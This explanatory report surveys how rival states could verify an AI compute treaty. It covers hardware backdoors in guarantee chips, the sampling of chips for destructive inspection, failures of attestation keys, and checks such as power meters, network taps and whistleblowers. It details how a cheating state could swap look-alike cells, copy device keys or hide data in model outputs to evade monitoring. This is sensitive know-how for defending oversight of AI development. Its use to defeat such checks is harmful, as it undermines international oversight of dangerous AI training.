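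Petrie and Aarne require guarantee hardware to have no backdoors for surveillance or control, which protects the host state, and no intentional security flaws, which protects the verifying state from false passes. To address the host state's fear of a remote shutdown, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that no outside signal could trigger the circuit. The host state would still have to confirm that the factory built the chip that way.

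### From source text to circuit board

A chip goes through five stages at which a rival could look for a backdoor.

| Stage | What engineers produce | What a rival can check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source design | Text that describes what the circuit does | Experts can read it, simulate it and prove some of its properties | A deliberate weakness may look like an ordinary design choice |
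| Synthesis and layout | A file that gives the position of every component and wire | Independent software can check that the layout does what the text describes | Some components may come from suppliers who keep their designs secret |
| Masks | Patterned plates that print each layer onto the silicon | Inspectors can compare the plates with the layout file | The factory could swap a plate after the inspection |
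| Finished silicon | The chip | A laboratory can photograph its layers and compare them with the layout | The inspection destroys the chip, and some changes don't show |
| Assembled board | The secure element, accelerator and other parts, wired together | Photographs and X-rays can show extra parts or connections | Another component could send false data to a genuine secure element |

Each stage needs its own check. A chip that matches its layout perfectly will still have a backdoor if the layout had one, and the factory can make a chip that differs from a clean source design.

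Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to decide whether a scan of a chip matches the source text. Because the scan shows shapes and the text describes behaviour, it is easier to compare each with the layout file than with the other. But the chipmaker would then have to hand over the layout, one of its most valuable secrets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that international inspectors evaluate the designs and confirm that a few randomly chosen chips match them. It warns that they may have to repeat such tests throughout the design process. In *Part III* of the guarantee-hardware study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose protecting the mask stage by locking the factory's machines to the agreed design and requiring a representative of the international body to authorise any change.

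### What open designs make checkable

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish the source code for their circuits, so engineers in both countries can read it and run their own tests on it. Gloria Z notes that commercial products such as Chromebooks already use open designs of this kind, and names Tropic Square as another open project.

For the most part, only the logic is open. The factory or its suppliers usually provide the physical noise source for the random number generator, the one-time memory and the detailed layout of the basic components, and they keep these confidential. A dishonest designer who wanted to rig the keys would do it in the noise source. A treaty version of either design would therefore need open versions of these parts too, or suppliers willing to show them to both sides.

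Almost everything in a commercial accelerator is closed. According to Petrie and Aarne, NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small processors on each GPU. These processors use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, but that does not make NVIDIA's circuits open. One of them, the GSP, can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. If the same chip contained an open secure element, the closed components around it could give it false information.

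Petrie and Aarne would therefore place the guarantee processor on the path that data takes into and out of the accelerator. It could then measure that traffic itself instead of relying on the accelerator's figures. The two sides would have to inspect this smaller processor thoroughly, but could leave more of the accelerator closed to inspection. The method suits large training runs best, because their accelerators constantly exchange data.

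Chipmakers might instead show their closed designs to auditors. Gloria Z objects that this only moves the trust from the manufacturer to the auditor. This objection is serious for the public, who cannot send their own auditor, but less so for two governments that can each send one.

### Comparing photographs with design files

In the best public test of silicon inspection, from 2023, Puschner and colleagues examined four chips made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where smaller numbers mean smaller components. They ground and etched the chips, took several thousand electron microscope images of the lowest layers and compared these with the design files, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

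The research team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one member secretly changed the design files instead. The others then looked for differences between the chips and the files without knowing where the changes were. They found 37 of the 40, and the software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip's logic. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust can hide a row of cells.

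That success rate of over 90 per cent hides a weaker result. In 24 of the 40 changes, the team had swapped one working cell for another, six on each chip. At 28 nanometres, the software missed half of those swaps. Dorschel and colleagues later ran an improved method on the same images:

| Process | Swapped cells | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
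| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The new method found every swap, but bright flaws in the 65-nanometre images caused thousands of false alarms. Puschner's team also did not choose swaps for being hard to see, whereas a skilled attacker would.

Dorschel and colleagues therefore looked for cells that do different jobs but look alike. In the images, the vertical connections in each cell appear as bright dots. The researchers overlaid the dots of two cells and calculated the fraction that matched. If 12 of 16 dots match, the score is 0.75, and a score of 1 means the patterns are identical. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three larger processes and 0.5 for the 28-nanometre one.

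Five pairs of cells had a score of 1 at 28 nanometres, one at 40, one at 90 and none at 65. Most look-alikes were logical opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and a cell that reverses it. Sharper images of the same kind would not distinguish cells whose dots are in the same places.

A few such cells can undermine a chip's security. In a design exercise, Dorschel and colleagues altered Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version was enough to make it treat every program as fully trusted, though they never manufactured the altered design. In a secure element, a flaw like this could give unapproved software access to the signing key.

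Designers of new chips can leave out cells that are easily confused with one another, so that any such cell a factory inserts has no genuine look-alike in the design. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28-nanometre design increased its area by only 0.013 per cent and slowed it by only 0.047 per cent. A treaty should require this, but the requirement has to be in place before the chips are made.

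Dorschel and colleagues consider only an attacker who swaps cells from the normal library, and they accept that no practical defence exists against an attacker without limits. A dishonest factory could, for example, change the impurities that control how a transistor behaves while leaving every shape the same. Special microscope methods can reveal such changes, but using them across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult. Detecting changes to the wiring in higher layers would also require more images than the 2023 team took.

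### The distance to current AI chips

Factories began mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in about 2011. NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022, uses a process from the 5-nanometre family. These names are no longer exact measurements, but the H100's components are much smaller and closer together than those of a 28-nanometre chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, though they base this on only one 28-nanometre library.

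X-rays can show finer details. In 2024, a team at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland imaged part of a 7-nanometre processor at a resolution of about 4 nanometres. But the sample was only a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and the X-rays came from a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

The number of cells is another obstacle. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, or about 4 billion cells if the average cell has 20 transistors. At the 2023 rate of roughly one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to examine more than a million false alarms per chip. A secure element with 500,000 cells would produce about 170, which a small team could check by hand.

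A separate secure element made with an older process is easier to check, because its larger components are easier to photograph and destroying samples costs little. But a separate part is also easier to disconnect. Petrie and Aarne similarly note that spreading the guarantee hardware throughout the accelerator makes it harder to disable but also harder to audit. As a compromise, they suggest a dedicated block on the chip with a published design.

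### How many chips to destroy

Electron microscope inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. The sampling formula for tampered chips applies here too, with *f* as the fraction that has a backdoor. For a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, inspectors need

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *f*), or roughly 3 / *f*.

| Altered chips | Sample needed | Cost at $30,000 per accelerator | Cost at $5 per secure element |
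|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | $9 million | $1,500 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | $90 million | $15,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | $900 million | $150,000 |

The $5 price is invented, and the costs leave out the laboratory work, which would be much more expensive than the small chips.

The calculation assumes that the verifying state chooses the sample at random and that the inspection never misses an altered chip. The first assumption fails if the host state or the factory can predict which chips the inspectors will take. Inspectors should therefore choose the chips after the factory has finished the batch and keep custody of them until they reach the laboratory.

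The second assumption is harder to satisfy. If the laboratory recognised each altered chip only half the time, and its mistakes were independent, doubling the sample to about 600 would restore the 95 per cent chance at *f* = 1%. But the mistakes would probably not be independent, because a factory that used two look-alike cells would use the same two in every altered chip. A laboratory that missed them in one chip could miss them in all the others.

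Inspectors can examine fewer chips if they take into account how factories make them. A mask for a small chip carries many copies of the design side by side. If it has 100 copies and the factory alters one, 1 per cent of the chips will have the backdoor. Inspectors would be certain to include an altered chip if they examined one from each position on the mask, which would take 100 chips instead of 300. They would have to record each chip's position before the factory cut up the wafer. The factory could also use a different mask for a few wafers, so inspectors should repeat the check for each production batch.

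Random sampling is unlikely to catch a very small batch of altered chips. One wafer holds about 60 chips the size of an H100, and about 32 of them running secretly for a year could reach the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a factory made a million chips and altered those on one wafer, a sample of 3,000 would have only about a 16 per cent chance of including an altered chip.

Aarne and Petrie propose giving each customer a random selection of chips to make such a batch harder to use. A host state that bought 10,000 of the million would then receive 0.6 altered chips on average. This works less well when most of a factory's chips stay in one country, as Huawei's do, because that country's government could collect the altered chips from their owners.

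They would also let outside researchers obtain random chips to attack, and would pay specialist teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to corrupt the production process. An attacker would then have to evade several kinds of checks, but the researchers would still need an inspection method that can detect the attacker's change.

### Authentication and certification in arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead, they may measure its radiation, but a full measurement could reveal how the warhead works. Researchers have therefore built instruments with an "information barrier", which analyse the radiation internally and show only a green or red light.

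The inspectors worry that the instrument will always indicate a pass, while the host worries that it will record the warhead's secrets. Arms control specialists call the work that gives the inspectors confidence in the equipment "authentication" and the work that gives the host confidence in it "certification". This use of "certification" is unrelated to public key certificates.

The two aims conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the instrument alone. The host could use that time to install a circuit that always shows a pass, and the inspectors could use it to install a recorder. Once the instrument has measured a real warhead, the host will usually refuse to let it leave, so the inspectors cannot take it apart afterwards. The same applies to an accelerator that has held a secret AI model, so inspectors should take samples before delivery.

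One answer is to build several identical instruments. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the rest home to dismantle. If the host has altered one of ten instruments, it has a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will choose that one for the measurement. If it has altered two or more, the inspectors will take home at least one altered instrument. But a data centre with 10,000 chips cannot destroy nine for each one it uses, so inspectors under a chip treaty have to dismantle a much smaller share.

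The two states can also design the hardware together. Britain and Norway began working together on warhead verification in 2007 and developed an information barrier that both sides could examine. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser went further and built a prototype around the 6502, a 1975 processor with only about 3,500 transistors. Its designers could hardly have planned to cheat in a warhead inspection decades later.

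An AI accelerator cannot use such a simple processor, but its secure element could be fairly simple if it only had to sign a few messages a week. Petrie and Aarne want their guarantee processor to do much more, ideally repeating the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. That would give stronger evidence of what the accelerator had done, but the processor would be larger and harder to inspect.

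### Which parts to design together

Aarne and Petrie divide the parts according to how well experts can check them after someone else has designed them:

| Part | Preferred approach | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and other software | Adapt an existing design and review it | Experts can read it and prove some of its properties |
| Logic of the guarantee processor | Adapt an existing design and review it | The same methods work on circuit descriptions |
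| Secure enclosure | Design it jointly from the start | Physical security is a less established science, with fewer formal methods |

This division is sensible, but it applies only to the processor's design. A mathematical proof about the source text does not show what the factory made, so samples of the finished chips still need checking, even when the design has been well reviewed.

Makers of existing commercial designs also usually plan for attackers weaker than a state and hurry to release products before their competitors. The security circuits in these designs may depend on other proprietary parts, which would make them hard for another manufacturer to copy. Aarne and Petrie would rather start with open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, and have governments and philanthropists fund them more.

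Publication alone may not remove suspicion. Aarne and Petrie cite two American encryption standards that people suspected the National Security Agency (NSA) of weakening. The first, DES, used tables of numbers that the NSA had influenced and nobody had publicly explained. Researchers learned in the 1990s that the tables made the cipher stronger against a secret method of attack, although its key was too short. The second was a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Anyone who had chosen its published constants in a particular way could predict its output, and NIST withdrew it in 2014.

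In both cases, outsiders could read the standard but not tell why the designers had chosen those numbers. In joint design, each side must justify its choices while the other can still reject them. A government that proposed an odd constant or a thin section of enclosure wall would have to explain why the alternatives were worse.

If the two blocs cannot work together that closely, each could design the enclosures for the other's chips. The bloc that wanted to prevent tampering would then build the protection. Aarne and Petrie think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the processor that would let it restrict its rival's chips.

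Another possibility is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne point out that its regular structure may be easier to compare with photographs. The parties could also load different configurations that do the same job, so a factory could not predict which part of the chip would handle the verdict. The configuration would then need the same measurement and review as firmware, because otherwise the host state could load its own.

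Joint design takes time, so Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard that uses existing technology. For chips already in service, the parties could still review the firmware and inspect random samples, but they could not remove confusing cells or examine a closed design without its owner's consent.

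## What each broken link allows, and what other evidence can catch it

A hidden circuit could falsify the verdicts of every chip of one model, rather than those of a single chip, as a copied key could. To compare these failures, suppose the treaty register lists 100,000 accelerators, each able to do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. They came from five factories, each with a provisioning certificate that covers 20,000 chips.

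### Seven failures in one fleet

Each row of the table assumes that the rest of the chain still works.

| What fails | False verdicts it allows | Chips affected | Visible in the reports? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One device key: someone copies it | Any verdict in that chip's name | 1 | No, unless the real chip also reports | Revoke the key; inspectors install a new one |
| One provisioning certificate: someone steals its signing key | "Pass" from chips that do not exist | Any number of fake chips; 20,000 real ones come under suspicion | No, but a public log would show extra certificates | Revoke the certificate; certify the 20,000 registered keys again |
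| Firmware signing key: someone steals it | "Pass" from altered firmware on real chips | Up to 100,000 | Yes, as an unknown hash | Reject the hash; replace the key, or the chips if the key is built in |
| Reference values: someone adds a bad hash | "Pass" from signed firmware that the parties never approved | Up to 100,000 | No, but the parties could compare lists | Correct the list; check stored reports again |
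| Root key: someone steals it | "Pass" from fake chips in the name of any factory | Any number of fake chips; all 100,000 real ones come under suspicion | No, but a public log would show extra certificates | Create a new root; certify all registered keys again |
| Clock: the host state changes it | "Pass" for a week that has not finished | Up to 100,000 | Only if nonces mark the start and end of each period | Keep the keys; treat the affected weeks as unconfirmed |
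| Revocation service: it gives false answers | None by itself, but stolen keys keep working | Those with stolen keys; all 100,000 if it rejects good keys | Sometimes, as an old list or conflicting answers | Get a correct list; check stored reports again |

The number of chips affected is a poor guide to the danger. A thief with the firmware signing key could alter all 100,000 chips, but the verifying state would see an unknown hash in the next report. A copied device key affects only one chip but leaves no sign. The host state would need about 32 such keys, or 0.03 per cent of the fleet, to hide enough work in a year to reach the strict limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

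Stealing the root key or a provisioning key lets the host state create fake chips that report "pass", but these chips cannot compute anything. The state therefore gains only if it has real accelerators to hide behind the false identities and inspectors did not challenge each chip in person at registration.

The worst case in this fleet combines two rows, secure boot and the list of approved hashes, which normally back each other up. Someone who controlled both the signing key and the list could run altered firmware on every chip, and no report would look wrong. The 100,000 chips together would then reach the strict limit in less than three hours. NVIDIA currently controls both the key and the list for its own chips, which is another reason for the parties to keep their own list.

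A false reference value is the easiest failure to recover from, because the verifying state can search its stored reports for the bad hash and reject only the verdicts in reports that contain it.

A new root key could recertify the 100,000 registered public keys without anyone visiting a data centre. If nobody had checked those keys in person, inspectors covering 200 chips a day would need 500 days to check them all.

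### More links, more ways to fail

Adding signatures to a verdict can make it less safe, because every link has to hold, just as all six claims behind Monday's "pass" had to be true. If seven independent links each have a 98 per cent chance of holding, the chance that they all hold is about 87 per cent. Adding an online checking service, a time server and the server processor's own attestation would make ten links and lower that chance to about 82 per cent.

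An extra check helps only if it can reject a false verdict that the others accept. Suppose that one certificate check accepts a false verdict 10 per cent of the time. If a second check fails independently, both accept it only

0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that both certificates come from the same chipmaker, and that there is an 8 per cent chance its government has ordered it to cheat. In that case, both checks fail. Otherwise, each check has about a 2.2 per cent chance of failing through some separate mistake, which keeps its total failure rate at 10 per cent. The chance that both fail is

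0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8 per cent.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The second certificate has barely helped, and a third from the same company would make almost no difference.

| Checks | Chance that all of them accept a false verdict |
|---|---|
| One certificate | 10% |
| Two certificates from one chipmaker | 8% |
| One certificate and an independent power meter that misses 30% of violations | 3% |
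| Two independent certificates | 1% |

Even a rather poor power meter is worth more here than the chipmaker's second certificate.

Relying on the same company is only one reason two checks might fail together. Two secure elements can copy the same false figure from the accelerator, and one team of corrupt inspectors can approve both a seal and a camera. Deliberate cheating also differs from accidental failure because the host state can wait until it knows how to defeat every check. The parties should therefore choose checks that the host state would need different tools, suppliers and accomplices to defeat.

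### The six layers

Baker and colleagues organise verification in this way. They divide it into four tasks:

- confirm that declared work happened as described;
- confirm that this work obeyed the rule;
- look for undeclared work in known data centres;
- look for hidden data centres.

They then describe six "layers", each a group of similar methods that could in principle do all four tasks.

| Layer | What could contradict a false "pass" | Main weakness |
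|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | Signed records of the code and data it used | A hardware flaw may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | Encryption; the best taps need redesigned equipment next to the chip |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | More power use than the declared work needs | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | A report from someone involved | The host state may involve only a few loyal people |
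| Staff interviews | Accounts that do not agree | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages or a human source | Other governments may be unable to check it |

The signed verdict is part of the on-chip layer. It can help with the first three tasks but not with hidden data centres, since unregistered chips send no reports. For hidden data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-proof chips that refuse to run work that breaks the rules, though this brings the risks of a remote shutdown.

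Each layer is only as strong as its weakest task, because a host state will cheat where it is least likely to be caught. But any one layer may be enough to expose the cheating. Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent", which seems fair for a power meter and a signing key. It is less convincing for whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence, which all depend on people. If only ten carefully chosen engineers know about the cheating, all three become weaker together.

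In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of the main proposals for AI treaties, every proposal that includes on-chip verification also includes monitoring outside the chip and inspectors on site.

### Power, traffic and repeated work

Suppose a hidden server with a copied key reports that chip 48213 was idle all week. A power meter on the rack could still show that the chip was running at full load, because the copied key can't be used to change the meter reading.

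Power meters are better at catching large violations. If each accelerator uses 1,200 watts, the fleet uses 120 megawatts, and a metering error of 1 per cent could hide 1,000 accelerators. Those accelerators would take about 12 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but more than three years to perform 10<sup>26</sup>. Metering individual racks or chips would reduce the error, but would require making and installing many more meters.

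A meter also cannot easily distinguish forbidden work from permitted work that uses the same power. The host state could say that the chip had spent the week answering customers' questions when it had been training a model. To check this, the verifying state would ask for records of a few randomly chosen minutes and repeat the calculations on computers it trusts. If the results do not match, either the declaration is false or the test itself went wrong.

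The sample can be small. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if one record in a thousand is false. That chance does not depend on the total number of records. If every chip in the fleet of 100,000 produced the same number of records, and 32 chips produced only false ones, one round of 3,200 checks would have a 64 per cent chance of finding a false record. Three rounds would raise the chance to 95 per cent.

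Baker and colleagues warn that repeating the work may not catch a host state that invents records of work it never did. The verifying state may also need accelerators of the same model, which could contain the same backdoor. Imitating the chip in software could avoid that need, but one of their interviewees estimated that it would cost around 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

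Network taps provide a different kind of evidence, because chips that train a model together exchange data in a recognisable pattern. But a tap is of little use if the traffic is encrypted and the host state does not share the key. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink, for example, would hide the data from a tap installed under a treaty.

### Inspectors, staff and intelligence agencies

As well as challenging racks, inspectors can visit a data centre during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites to look for hidden rooms and pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

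Staff are a useful source of evidence because large AI projects employ many people. Published contributor lists include 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Under the programme that Baker and colleagues propose, employees could see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and would regularly meet the verifying state's officials in person. An engineer who knew a declaration was false could then say so without seeking out a foreign official. Rewards and anonymous reporting would further encourage staff to come forward.

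People can also expose attacks on the chain itself. One interviewee with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing chip design, because such a change needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Extracting 32 keys in a laboratory takes far fewer people. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some engineering work, which would leave fewer people to interview.

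Finding hidden data centres is mainly a job for intelligence agencies. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the limit on computation falls, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before monitoring known ones does.

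### Cankaya's case for doing without trusted chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rival states do not need a chip that both of them trust. Each can use its own processors to check the other's, as long as both can inspect the cables and simple optical parts that connect them. The proposed system works roughly like this:

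1. A network tap computes hashes of all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifying state. An optical splitter gives the host state a copy of the signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
3. The host state stores the original data.
4. The verifying state later picks some hashes at random, and the host state supplies the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own facility.
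5. Each government's computer repeats the work and checks it against the rule. The result leaves only if the two agree.

The argument for this design is that it is hard to prove a chip has no hidden flaws. Cankaya points out that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear inspection could trust, and have succeeded only with very simple chips. An optical splitter, by contrast, can be just two fused glass fibres, which inspectors can examine under a microscope. The system would also work with accelerators already in service, and Cankaya wants it to be deployable within weeks or months.

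Repeating AI work still needs fast chips, which both sides may distrust. Cankaya proposes giving the fast chip the inputs but not the answer the host state claimed. A small, simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the claimed one. A compromised chip cannot copy an answer it has not received, so it has to do the calculation.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, describes the gateway in more detail. In its design, the gateway replaces unused or freely chosen parts of each network message with random numbers that both governments help generate, and sends the messages on a fixed schedule. This makes it harder for the host state to smuggle out results in the format or timing of ordinary traffic.

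The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's own answers. Computers may round numbers differently when they repeat a calculation, so the checker has to tolerate small differences, and the host state can hide data in them. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would stop most of this leak, and some AI developers have published software to do this.

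Nobody has yet tested the full gateway. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second. Other engineers have built some of the components at the higher speed. Because the gateway targets results that leave the building, it would not directly stop the host state from training a forbidden model and using it inside. For that, the parties would need power meters or more taps between the servers.

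### What on-chip checks add

The main arguments for on-chip checks predate Cankaya's paper, but they still show what a system outside the chip would miss. Baker and colleagues argue that on-chip features offer the clearest view of a chip's work, because every outside method has to infer that work from traffic, power use or people. A working on-chip count could therefore catch a violation small enough to fall within a power meter's margin of error.

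On-chip features also stay with an accelerator when someone moves it, whereas a gateway in one data centre provides no information about a chip that has been moved to another. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that can report their location, confirm which other chips they are connected to, or run only with a valid licence. New hardware takes years to reach data centres, so O'Gara and colleagues want researchers to develop these tools before governments decide whether they need them.

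They accept that the chips would need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states. Cankaya's answer is that full protection of this kind is unlikely in the near future, if it is possible at all. Both designs end up requiring a good deal of trust:

| | Checks on the chip | Checks outside the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The accelerator's circuits, firmware and factory | Each government's own processors, and optical parts that both inspect |
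| Physical security | Nobody has copied the key or altered the chip | No hidden cable, radio or power-line signal gets past the taps |
| Evidence | The chip counts its own work correctly | Both sides can repeat the recorded work accurately |
| Coverage | The register includes every relevant chip | The taps cover every relevant group of servers |

Cankaya's argument is stronger for a treaty that had to start with today's accelerators. Guards and cables are easier to inspect than billions of transistors, and the parties can replace a faulty tap without replacing the accelerator. On-chip verdicts become more valuable if the limit is low or chips move often, provided the hardware improves. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that states could begin with methods closer to ready and add stronger on-chip security later.

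Using both would make cheating considerably harder, because a stolen device key does not let the host state forge network hashes, and a hidden cable does not let it sign a verdict. The parties would still have to keep the two systems independent, with different suppliers and inspection teams.

### When the evidence disagrees

Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. A power check that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of chips each week will flag about 100 in the fleet of 100,000. A second check with the same error rate will wrongly flag about another 100. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same chip in the same week only about once every ten weeks.

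One alarm should therefore lead to questions and perhaps a visit, and two independent alarms about the same chip should lead to a more serious response. If nothing happened until there were two alarms, the host state would have to defeat only one of the checks to avoid a response. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if governments treated every technical fault as a violation, and that cheating becomes safer if the host state can explain every alarm as a fault. The two sides should test the system together beforehand to learn which faults are common.

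Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifying state could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular chips, then demand more intrusive checks on them, and finally demand that the host state temporarily switch off the cluster. A treaty could set a deadline for each step, so that the host state could not keep the suspected chips running while officials argued about a faulty meter.
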